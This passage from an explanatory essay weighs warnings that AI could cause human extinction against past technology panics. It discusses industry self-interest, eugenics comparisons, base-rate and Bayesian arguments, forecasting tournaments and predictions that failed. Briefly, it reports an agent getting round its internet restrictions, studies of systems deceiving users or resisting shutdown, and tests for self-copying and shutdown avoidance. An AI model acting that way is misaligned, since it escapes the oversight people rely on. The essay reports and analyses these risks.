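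Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. A longtermist and an ordinary voter who both expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years would both want to prevent it, because it would kill them and their children. This is right for large, near dangers. But among people who put the chance at one in a billion, only those who gave enormous weight to future generations would reorganise society to prevent it, so their philosophy would matter a great deal.

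### Who gains from the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, argues in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that fear sells AI. When Altman calls his company's work frightening, he also tells investors and recruits that it is powerful. Yudkowsky has no AI product to sell, but Weiss-Blatt says alarm is his career and source of income. She notes that Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's €4 million budget for 2021. In 2023 the institute published the letter calling for a six-month pause. She also quotes the technology executive Keith Teare, who called the letter elitist for its assumption that other people could not be trusted with AI.

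Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a political version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). When tobacco executives met in New York in 1953 to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful, they responded by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about future catastrophes so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and so that only the companies seem able to control what they have made. He points out that executives who signed the 2023 letter did not pause their own work. Musk set up a new AI company, xAI, the same month.

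Kayser-Bril also says that government papers on AI risk from a few years earlier, such as American ones from 2016, did not mention the collapse of society. But an October 2016 White House report discussed the fear that machines beyond human control could leave people extinct, and advised that the fear should have little effect on current policy. So politicians did not first hear of the idea from company executives in 2023, though they took it much more seriously after that.

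His account of European law is partly right. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction and then praised the companies' voluntary rules. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 added duties for the makers of the most powerful general models that were missing from the Commission's 2021 draft, such as testing for large-scale risks. The later delays fit his argument better. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, as The National Law Review reported, and those rules mostly concern present harms such as discrimination.

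In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the present harms of AI. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Politicians and newspapers may behave differently, since they have limited time and space.

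Events in 2026 are hard to explain as marketing. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to ask AI companies to coordinate the speed of their work and to let outside evaluators in. Altman agreed, according to the news agency ANI. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October. Such decisions cost money, but they also followed security failures, so they do not prove that OpenAI acted out of public spirit.

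Companies can still gain from general limits that also slow their rivals. Anthropic's behaviour has been mixed. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would not stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported.

The charge of self-interest is weakest against people who gave something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. These sacrifices are good evidence that they believe what they say, though sincere people can be wrong.

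Worry about AI also extends beyond an elite. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In an earlier Pew comparison, 51% of the public but only 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited. These questions cover AI in general, so people may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than extinction. A small number of experts and donors did much to put extinction on the political agenda, but opponents of regulation have rich backers too. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

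### Where the two movements differ

Eugenicists needed the claim that some people were worth less than others to justify sterilising people like Carrie Buck. The warning about AI is that everyone would die, whatever their ancestry or intelligence, so it does not depend on such a ranking. Some people who give the warning do rank kinds of mind, as Yudkowsky's remark about children shows, but Bannon and many others give it while rejecting that ranking.

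Eugenic laws also targeted people with very little power, such as Buck and other inmates of institutions. Limits on training large AI models would first restrict some of the richest companies in the world, which employ lobbyists and can go to court.

The eugenicists' prediction that intelligence would fall was easier to test than the warning that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers could check the prediction by testing Scottish schoolchildren, but nobody can safely run a trial of whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether present systems deceive their users or resist being switched off, but drawing conclusions about extinction from those results requires further argument. The difficulty of testing the warning doesn't make it false, but it means that people could believe a mistaken version for a long time.

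Open dissent helps limit that problem. Many geneticists kept their doubts about eugenics to themselves. Under Stalin, the state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, Crichton's second example of politicised science, and sent geneticists who disagreed with him to prison camps. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction face nothing like this. LeCun, who won computing's highest prize together with Hinton and Bengio, has told large audiences for years that their fears are mistaken. Social pressure may still matter in companies or research groups where most colleagues share a view and a few donors pay the salaries.

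### Emergency measures against AI

Critics answer that stopping AI could also require coercion, and the proposals give them reason to worry. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres. Truthdig also reports that when someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he said that enough should survive to form a viable population with a food supply, because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars. India's population programme also began with people who thought an emergency justified harsh methods.

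Strict limits on AI could reach beyond the big companies. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to monitor any collection of computing power larger than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They also want governments to outlaw publishing research that makes AI training more efficient. As computers improve, such a rule on computing power would cover more universities and small firms. In a 2019 paper on dangerous technologies in general, Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly, so that the authorities can stop anyone building a weapon of mass destruction. He presented it as a possibility to consider and discussed how a government might abuse it.

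Brennan replies that Torres has the same problem. Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan cannot see how governments would enforce it without the threat of military action. He adds that since 1945 leaders of nuclear powers have weighed the risk of war against other dangers, for example when NATO decided to help Ukraine. The comparison is fair, but it supports caution as much as it excuses Yudkowsky, because those leaders have come close to disaster more than once.

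Coercion alone does not make a measure resemble eugenics, since governments also use force to collect taxes, quarantine the sick and stop people from building nuclear weapons. The eugenic laws were wrong because they permanently harmed innocent people and were based on mostly false claims about heredity. Inspecting chips would not do that kind of harm, but a war over a data centre would.

### What the comparison can justify

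The history of eugenics is a good reason to question the values of people who warn about AI or build it. When they say they want to protect humanity, one can ask whether they mean people alive now and their children, or whatever beings come next. Anyone who would accept the replacement of ordinary people should say so openly, because most voters would want to know. It is also reasonable to ask who funds the research, whether those donors also fund critics, and what a company would gain from the rules it proposes.

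Proposed measures need the closest attention, because the harm from eugenics came from the measures adopted, including sterilisation laws, some of which lasted for decades. A law to limit AI could carry an expiry date, so that legislators have to review the evidence before renewing it. It could also let people challenge an inspector's decision in court. These safeguards would be worth having even if the danger were certain, because frightened governments can misuse powers they need.

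None of these checks can show whether an advanced AI system would escape human control. Penrose did much to discredit the eugenicists' account of mental disability by studying patients. Judging the warning about AI similarly requires studying AI systems to learn what they can do, what aims they acquire in training, and whether people can correct them.

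## How far past false alarms should lower a probability

People who argue from past panics treat earlier false alarms as evidence about AI. They can use probability theory to work out how much, if at all, this evidence should change an estimate, but they have to supply some of the numbers from their own judgement.

### One false alarm or a long list

In his 2024 reply to the coffee comparison, Scott Alexander wrote that he did not understand how anyone could find it convincing. He argued that everybody already knows people sometimes worry about nothing, so one more example should not change anyone's mind. He added that if you doubt you will win the lottery, nobody can prove you wrong by naming someone who did.

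How someone found the example also matters. Alexander imagines someone arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If they went looking for points in Russia's favour, the tanks show only that Russia is better in at least one respect, which anyone could have guessed. If they came across the fact by chance, it should count for slightly more.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think it equally likely that 90% of past alarms about technology were false and that 50% were. Someone draws one alarm at random from a complete list, and it turns out to be false. That result is 1.8 times as likely if the true share is 90% (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so your confidence in the 90% figure should rise from 50% to 64%. Five random draws, all false, would raise it to 95%. But someone who searches for a false alarm will find one whichever figure is right, so that example should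 leave your confidence at 50%. A hundred examples found this way shouldn't change it either, as long as history contains at least that many false alarms.

Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against overconfidence. He then noticed that it has the same flaw as the coffee argument, because one mistaken denial does not show that superintelligence is possible.

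The best way to repair the argument is to treat coffee as a reminder of many similar cases, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander replies that people can just as easily recall dangers they worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and al-Qaeda. Anyone who relies on the panics would need to show that needless alarm is more common than neglected danger. He concedes that hardly any everyday argument would meet that standard.

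A list that met this condition would have to select cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. For example, a historian could take every technology that a particular newspaper called dangerous in a particular decade, then find out what happened. The historian would also need to know how often real dangers arrived without any alarm.

### Ten kinds of invention and no extinction

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff counted technologies instead of alarms. He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in something close to human extinction. None of them caused an extinction, and his figures imply that they fell into ten distinct categories.

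Ten misses do not prove that the chance is zero, just as ten rolls of a die without a six do not prove that the die has no six. Freitas-Groff therefore treated the chance of extinction per invention as an unknown number and used a Beta distribution to describe what someone might believe about it before looking at history. The distribution has two settings, *a* and *b*, which work like *a* imaginary extinctions and *b* imaginary misses that the person has already seen. The estimate is the share of extinctions among all cases, real and imaginary:

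estimate = (*a* + extinctions) / (*a* + *b* + extinctions + misses)

He set both *a* and *b* to 0.5, a common choice for someone who claims to know almost nothing. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated probability that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (1 + *n*). With ten categories, that gives 1/22, or about 4.5%.

He also asked how high the true rate could be without making the record very surprising. If each category had carried a 37% chance of extinction, humanity would still have survived all ten about 1% of the time (0.63^10 ≈ 0.01). At 10%, it would have survived 35% of the time. The record is therefore good evidence that threatening inventions don't usually kill everyone, but it is compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable.

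The 4.5% depends heavily on the starting point. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which is like having already seen one extinction in a hundred cases, the probability would fall from 1% to 1/110, or 0.9%. The result also depends on what is counted. Freitas-Groff repeated the calculation with individual inventions instead of categories, and his results imply that he counted 91 of them.

| Prior | Estimate before looking at history | After 10 misses | After 91 misses |
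|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely | 50% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

After ten false alarms, the person who started at 50% cuts their estimate by a factor of eleven, while the person who started at 1% hardly changes theirs. Few people ever thought that a typical worrying invention had an even chance of killing everyone, so the large drop mostly corrects a starting estimate that almost no one held. After 91 false alarms, the starting points matter much less. But some of those inventions probably posed versions of the same danger, which makes surviving them less reassuring than surviving the same number of separate dangers.

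Freitas-Groff himself regards 4.5% as too high for an estimate based on history alone, because it starts from 50% and leaves out everything else people know, including that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. The calculation also treats AI as typical of the inventions on the list. Anyone who thinks AI is much more or much less dangerous than the others needs reasons specific to AI.

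### From one in ten thousand to one in six

Threatening inventions are only one of the reference classes that Freitas-Groff tried. For each one he estimated how often something comparable to extinction happens within fifty years:

| Reference class | What he counted | Weighted average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity | Chance of extinction from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar causes | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
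| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | The calculation above, with different ways of counting | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Faulty products | Recalls and deaths involving cars, medicines and meat | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| AI accidents so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people, extrapolated from reported incidents | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |

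He concludes that a reasonable starting estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2070 could lie anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His averages run from about 0.03% to 4%, depending largely on how he combines the figures. Two standard methods can give very different results. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the larger number dominates, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 0.1%, or about a fiftieth as much.

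The estimate based on species depends heavily on what counts as "a newly intelligent species". About half of the world's species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the estimate is 50% if humans are the right comparison for a superhuman AI. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has wiped out other species, so he also divides that figure by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6%. Dividing it by some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

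Freitas-Groff calls his work rough, and he chose the weights partly by intuition. He gives the most weight to the species comparison and very little to product recalls, because a faulty car is little like an AI that kills everyone. He thinks a risk of a few percent, or somewhat more than ten percent, fits the historical record well. A person has to rely almost entirely on the fate of the large animals to get a risk above one half.

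He was surprised that history gave more support to AI taking control than to AI causing human extinction. His starting estimate for the share of humanity's present resources that an advanced AI would control runs from 5% to 60%, depending on the reference class. Humans, governments and companies have all taken over large shares of the resources around them, while no invention has yet wiped out humanity.

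### What an alarm adds

Freitas-Groff's calculation gives a prior for the technology. The likelihood ratio measures how much someone should change that prior on hearing that people are alarmed. Here it is how often people raise an alarm about dangerous technologies divided by how often they raise one about harmless technologies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 new technologies, or 2%, are dangerous. If 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones cause alarm, there will be 18 true alarms and 294 false ones. If all you know about a technology is that it caused alarm, the chance that it is dangerous is 18 out of 312, or about 5.8%.

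In this example, 94% of alarms are false, yet the probability that a technology is dangerous nearly triples once someone raises an alarm about it. A sceptic therefore can't justify ignoring a new alarm just because most alarms are false.

The same calculation is often quicker with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

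A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. The likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 30%, or 3, so the new odds are 6 to 98, which is a probability of 5.8% again.

Now suppose the sceptic is right that people will panic about anything, and that they raise an alarm about 90% of harmless technologies as well as 90% of dangerous ones. The ratio is then 1. People raise 900 alarms, 18 of them about real dangers, so the chance of danger after an alarm is 2%, the same as before. The alarm is not evidence of danger or of safety, so it should not change the estimate.

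An alarm would lower the estimate only if people raised alarms more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. If they raised alarms about 60% of harmless technologies and 30% of dangerous ones, the 2% estimate would fall to about 1%. This could happen, because a strange new entertainment may attract more attention than a slow poison such as the lead in petrol. But we can't tell whether it does happen from a list of false alarms, because the list leaves out how people responded to real dangers.

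A record of false alarms can at most cancel the worry that a new alarm would otherwise justify. To lower the estimate below where it stood before the alarm, a sceptic needs other evidence, such as a good reason to think AI systems will remain easy to control.

The result also depends on which kind of alarm one counts. Newspapers warn about almost anything new, while specialists less often warn that their own work could kill everyone. If specialists gave such warnings for 50% of real dangers and 5% of harmless technologies, the ratio would be 10 and the 2% would become 17%. These numbers are also invented, and such warnings are too rare for anyone to estimate the real rates with much confidence.

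People can easily count the same history twice. Someone might choose a low prior because past inventions did not destroy humanity, and then discount warnings about AI because people wrongly feared some of those same inventions. The low prior already accounts for how those inventions turned out, so the discount is legitimate only if it is based on how people decide to raise alarms.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

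Psychologists say people take the "outside view" when they estimate the chances of an event from similar past cases, and the "inside view" when they reason from the details of the case at hand. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that, given equal skill in using either method, the outside view was much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in their book *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

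Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to how people use the term "outside view" in arguments. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he compares it to a traffic sign reading "argument stops here!" Once someone classes a claim with doomsday prophecies, anyone who wants to discuss the details looks biased. Yudkowsky thinks ending a discussion is reasonable only when the evidence is good enough to settle it, as the results of repeated experiments might be.

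Freitas-Groff agrees that base rates should start a discussion and not end it. He also answers the objection that people will just trade rival reference classes, which he calls "reference-class tennis". He says that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that setting them side by side shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low probability.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters to find 11 since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. That implies about a 2% chance of such a disaster each year. Events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common, so he puts the chance of losing 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

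If the same rule held for an event that killed everyone, the chance would be 0.02% a year, or about 1% in fifty years. That is almost 200 times Freitas-Groff's average for known threats to humanity. Steinhardt does not extend the rule that far, and there are no data to check it against. The early records are also incomplete, and the world has been unusually calm since about 1960.

All 11 disasters were wars, famines or epidemics. Many technologies appeared over the same centuries without causing a disaster on this scale, so Steinhardt thinks the arrival of a new technology alone is no reason to set a probability far above the base rate. This is a stronger form of the argument from past panics because he looked for disasters as well as false alarms.

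Steinhardt then looks at what caused past catastrophes, and this makes him more worried about AI. Apart from natural events that were large from the start, the causes were things that could copy themselves, such as germs and invasive species, or groups of people who worked together to gain land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, developers can train them to work together, and they may seek power. He therefore thinks AI resembles the historical causes of catastrophe more than most technologies do.

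His study of extinct animals also suggests when the comparison would fail. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, partly because they starve when the prey becomes scarce. Humans could hunt one species to extinction because they had plenty of other food. AI systems still need people to make their chips and run their power stations, so in this respect they are more like ordinary predators than human hunters. That would change if machines could do this work by themselves.

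The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these comparisons can produce a usable number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that we can learn nothing from past extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers can work out how often large impacts should happen from records of thousands of small ones, and physics helps them estimate the damage, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

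If no set of past events resembles AI closely enough to support an estimate of 10%, as they argue, then none supports an estimate near zero either. A sceptic who accepts their argument cannot say that AI is probably safe because earlier alarms were false.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under the article that uncertainty applies to both sides, and asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a democracy, those who want to limit people's freedom must justify doing so with reasons that others can accept. This principle puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but it doesn't establish how dangerous AI is.

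Their strongest claim, that the comparisons provide no evidence at all, goes too far. They say themselves that no reference class is perfect and that the difference is one of degree. A weak comparison can still rule out extreme views, as the ten kinds of invention rule out the idea that such inventions usually kill everyone, but it can't show whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 10%.

### Survivorship

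If an earlier invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so historians will always count zero human extinctions, whether past inventions were nearly harmless or humanity was extremely lucky.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten inventions each carried the same chance of causing extinction, either 30% or 1%. Humanity would survive all ten about 3% of the time at the higher risk and 90% of the time at the lower one. On the usual method, survival favours the lower risk by 32 to 1. But everyone who does this calculation has survived. If they take their own survival as given, they were certain to find that none of the ten caused extinction, whichever the risk was. The ratio is then 1, and the record doesn't help them judge which risk is more likely.

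Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in the journal Risk Analysis in 2010 that this effect leads people to underestimate the rate of the worst disasters. They called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". They thought the record could also be missing disasters short of extinction, because people would be less likely to exist after those too.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas denied in a 2024 working paper that there is any such bias. A story by another philosopher, John Leslie, helps explain Thomas's side of the dispute. Fifty trained marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. Although the prisoner could never have observed his own death, he should still suspect that they missed on purpose, since he was much more likely to survive if they did. Similarly, humanity's survival is some evidence that the risks of extinction were low.

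The disagreement is partly about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or assume it from the start. It is harder to resolve if there are many inhabited planets, because a few would survive even if the risk were very high, and their inhabitants would find a record like ours.

Survivorship bias may have only a small effect on estimates of natural dangers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019, from the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They modelled the bias and judged that it was unlikely to change the result much. People have had weapons that might be able to destroy civilisation for only about eighty years, so surviving that long is much weaker evidence about the risk from dangerous inventions.

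Survivorship bias hardly affects most of the cases that sceptics cite. If comic books had corrupted a generation, or the famines that Ehrlich predicted had come, many people would have survived to record it. The bias is a serious problem only for the claim that no invention has ever caused human extinction, and even there it does not show that AI is dangerous. Someone who threw out the ten misses would return to the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior's starting 50%, which was not based on evidence.

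### How forecasters used the past

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on the various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning, and could earn money for persuading others.

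For some threats they had a record to start from. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Alexander notes that centuries of data on natural plagues suggest a chance of about 25% per century of a very deadly one, or 20% by 2100. Forecasters can then lower that number because medicine has improved. They had no such record for AI, and there the two groups were far apart:

| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
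|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found few calculations behind the numbers. Most of the explanations were speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

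Few people changed their minds. The organisers later found that the participants who worried most about AI made extreme predictions about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when nobody can check their answers soon. This is a plausible reason for caution about high estimates, but nobody can soon check very low estimates for 2100 either.

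Alexander points out that if humanity is still here in 2100, that will be little help in judging whether a 3% or a 0.4% forecast of extinction was better. The chance of survival is 97% under the first forecast and 99.6% under the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

A superforecaster's success with elections and wars is also weak evidence that the same person can tell a tiny risk from a small one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

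### Eight weeks of argument

The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed. For the study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested many of the worried participants. The two groups are therefore not a fair sample of opinion, but the researchers wanted people who disagreed strongly and could explain why.

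Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met members of the other group on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

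The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

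Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would report that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, but it would still matter to both groups. Many sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without one.

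The groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group's median probability of a bad outcome within the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. This question covered a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. Both groups expected AI to outdo people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics also considered a 1% risk alarmingly high.

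Much of the remaining disagreement came from different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so something as sudden as human extinction is unlikely. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both groups drew on real history, and eight weeks of discussion did not settle which precedent AI resembles. One worried participant did lower an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

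## What warnings and reassurances about AI have got right and wrong

People have made predictions about AI for decades, and some can now be checked. These predictions are more direct evidence about today's warnings than the panics about trains or coffee. At the 2024 discussion where Sarah Guo mentioned trains and electricity, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

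Complaints like this often merge three kinds of statement:

- A dated prediction names an event and a year, so anyone can check it once the year has passed.
- A conditional warning says what will happen if something else happens first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The harmless release of a weaker system does not test that claim.
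- A call for regulation asks for a rule. People can want smoke alarms without predicting a fire.

The 2023 letter asking for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction and Yudkowsky's article in Time give no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Predictions whose dates have passed are more useful for judging the people who made them.

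### Dates that have passed

In Truthdig, Torres lists three failed predictions by Yudkowsky: a singularity in 2021 (which he soon changed to 2025), nanotechnology that would kill everyone by 2010, and a superintelligence built by his institute around 2008 or 2010. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Yudkowsky did get dates wrong, but this summary doesn't match his early writings.

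Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message he sent to a mailing list at 17, announced an essay on the singularity and urged people to reach it as fast as possible. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a calculation from his website. Computers were doubling in speed every two years. Once machines as capable as people did the research, the first doubling would take two years. The machines would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, and so on:

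2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An endless series of doublings would therefore fit into four years. Yudkowsky compared the growth of computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and found that the numbers "match in: 2021". Read literally, this means computers would equal the brain that year. Adding four years gives 2025, which may explain Torres's second date. The calculation assumes that only the speed of thought limits progress, although engineers also have to build factories and test chips. Papworth compared it to a joke forecast that a third of humanity would be Elvis impersonators by 2019. Yudkowsky's forecast was also a hope rather than a warning, since he added that he would like to get there sooner.

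In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", a prediction that the researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky thought that people were virtually certain to misuse the technology and that it could destroy the planet, but 2010 was his date for its arrival, not for extinction. He allowed for repeated cycles of war and recovery first. The guess was badly wrong, as was another he made that year, that a war would be fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

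In 2001 his institute expected its AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It said this was only a guess and depended on funding. Torres leaves out the range and the caveat. The forecast was wrong even with them, though it too was a promise rather than a warning.

Yudkowsky's defenders say it is unfair to judge him by what he wrote at about 20, and on his website he disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel admits that he deliberately chose unflattering examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. But he thinks the nanotechnology case is informative because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view of AI, which is also a confident forecast of doom from an emerging technology.

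He also criticises Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself with little computing power. Hanson put more weight on accumulated knowledge. Developers have since relied on enormous amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's view better, although neither man foresaw today's methods. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that a sudden jump could still come.

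Some of his later forecasts look better. In early 2022 he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected more gradual progress, gave it 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. One result proves little, but this one does not suggest that he always expects too much.

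Hinton also got a date wrong when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still train them, and many radiologists now use AI as an aid.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

Many people recall that in 2019 OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that the model turned out to be harmless. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an article urging the company to publish the model, uses the phrase "too dangerous to release" when describing the media coverage.

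OpenAI's own announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), is milder. It says that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abusive posts and spam, but it does not mention extinction or any other catastrophe. The researchers admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable. They called their decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said they were not sure it was right, and expected that others could copy their work.

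OpenAI released the model in stages instead. A medium version followed in May and a large one in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, its report from later that year, explains that the gaps between releases gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size. After the August release, OpenAI planned to release the full model within months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the large version changed its mind. Meanwhile, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers reproduced the work in whole or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, said he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He decided against it, and later became a prominent advocate of the view that AI could cause extinction.

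When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The warning about GPT-2 therefore looks premature, though it has held up better as a warning about this kind of technology, because spammers and propagandists use later, more capable models.

The EFF, a digital rights group, made a better criticism at the time when it objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. Outsiders could not check whether the dangers were real because OpenAI did not let them examine the model.

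### Computing thresholds that were too low

Some proposals for regulation look premature too. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. It thought these models could pose an existential risk if their aims were badly wrong. Developers would need outside audits and strong security, and would have to withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy".

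OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta used more to train Llama 2, which it let people download. Nobody has reported a catastrophe from either model. Governments set their thresholds higher. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses large-scale risks.

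Proposing a threshold means judging where danger might begin, and The Future Society's judgement was far too cautious. It was not a failed prediction, because the organisation did not predict that a model at the bottom of its range would kill anyone. But critics can fairly remember the misjudgement when the same people propose another threshold.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

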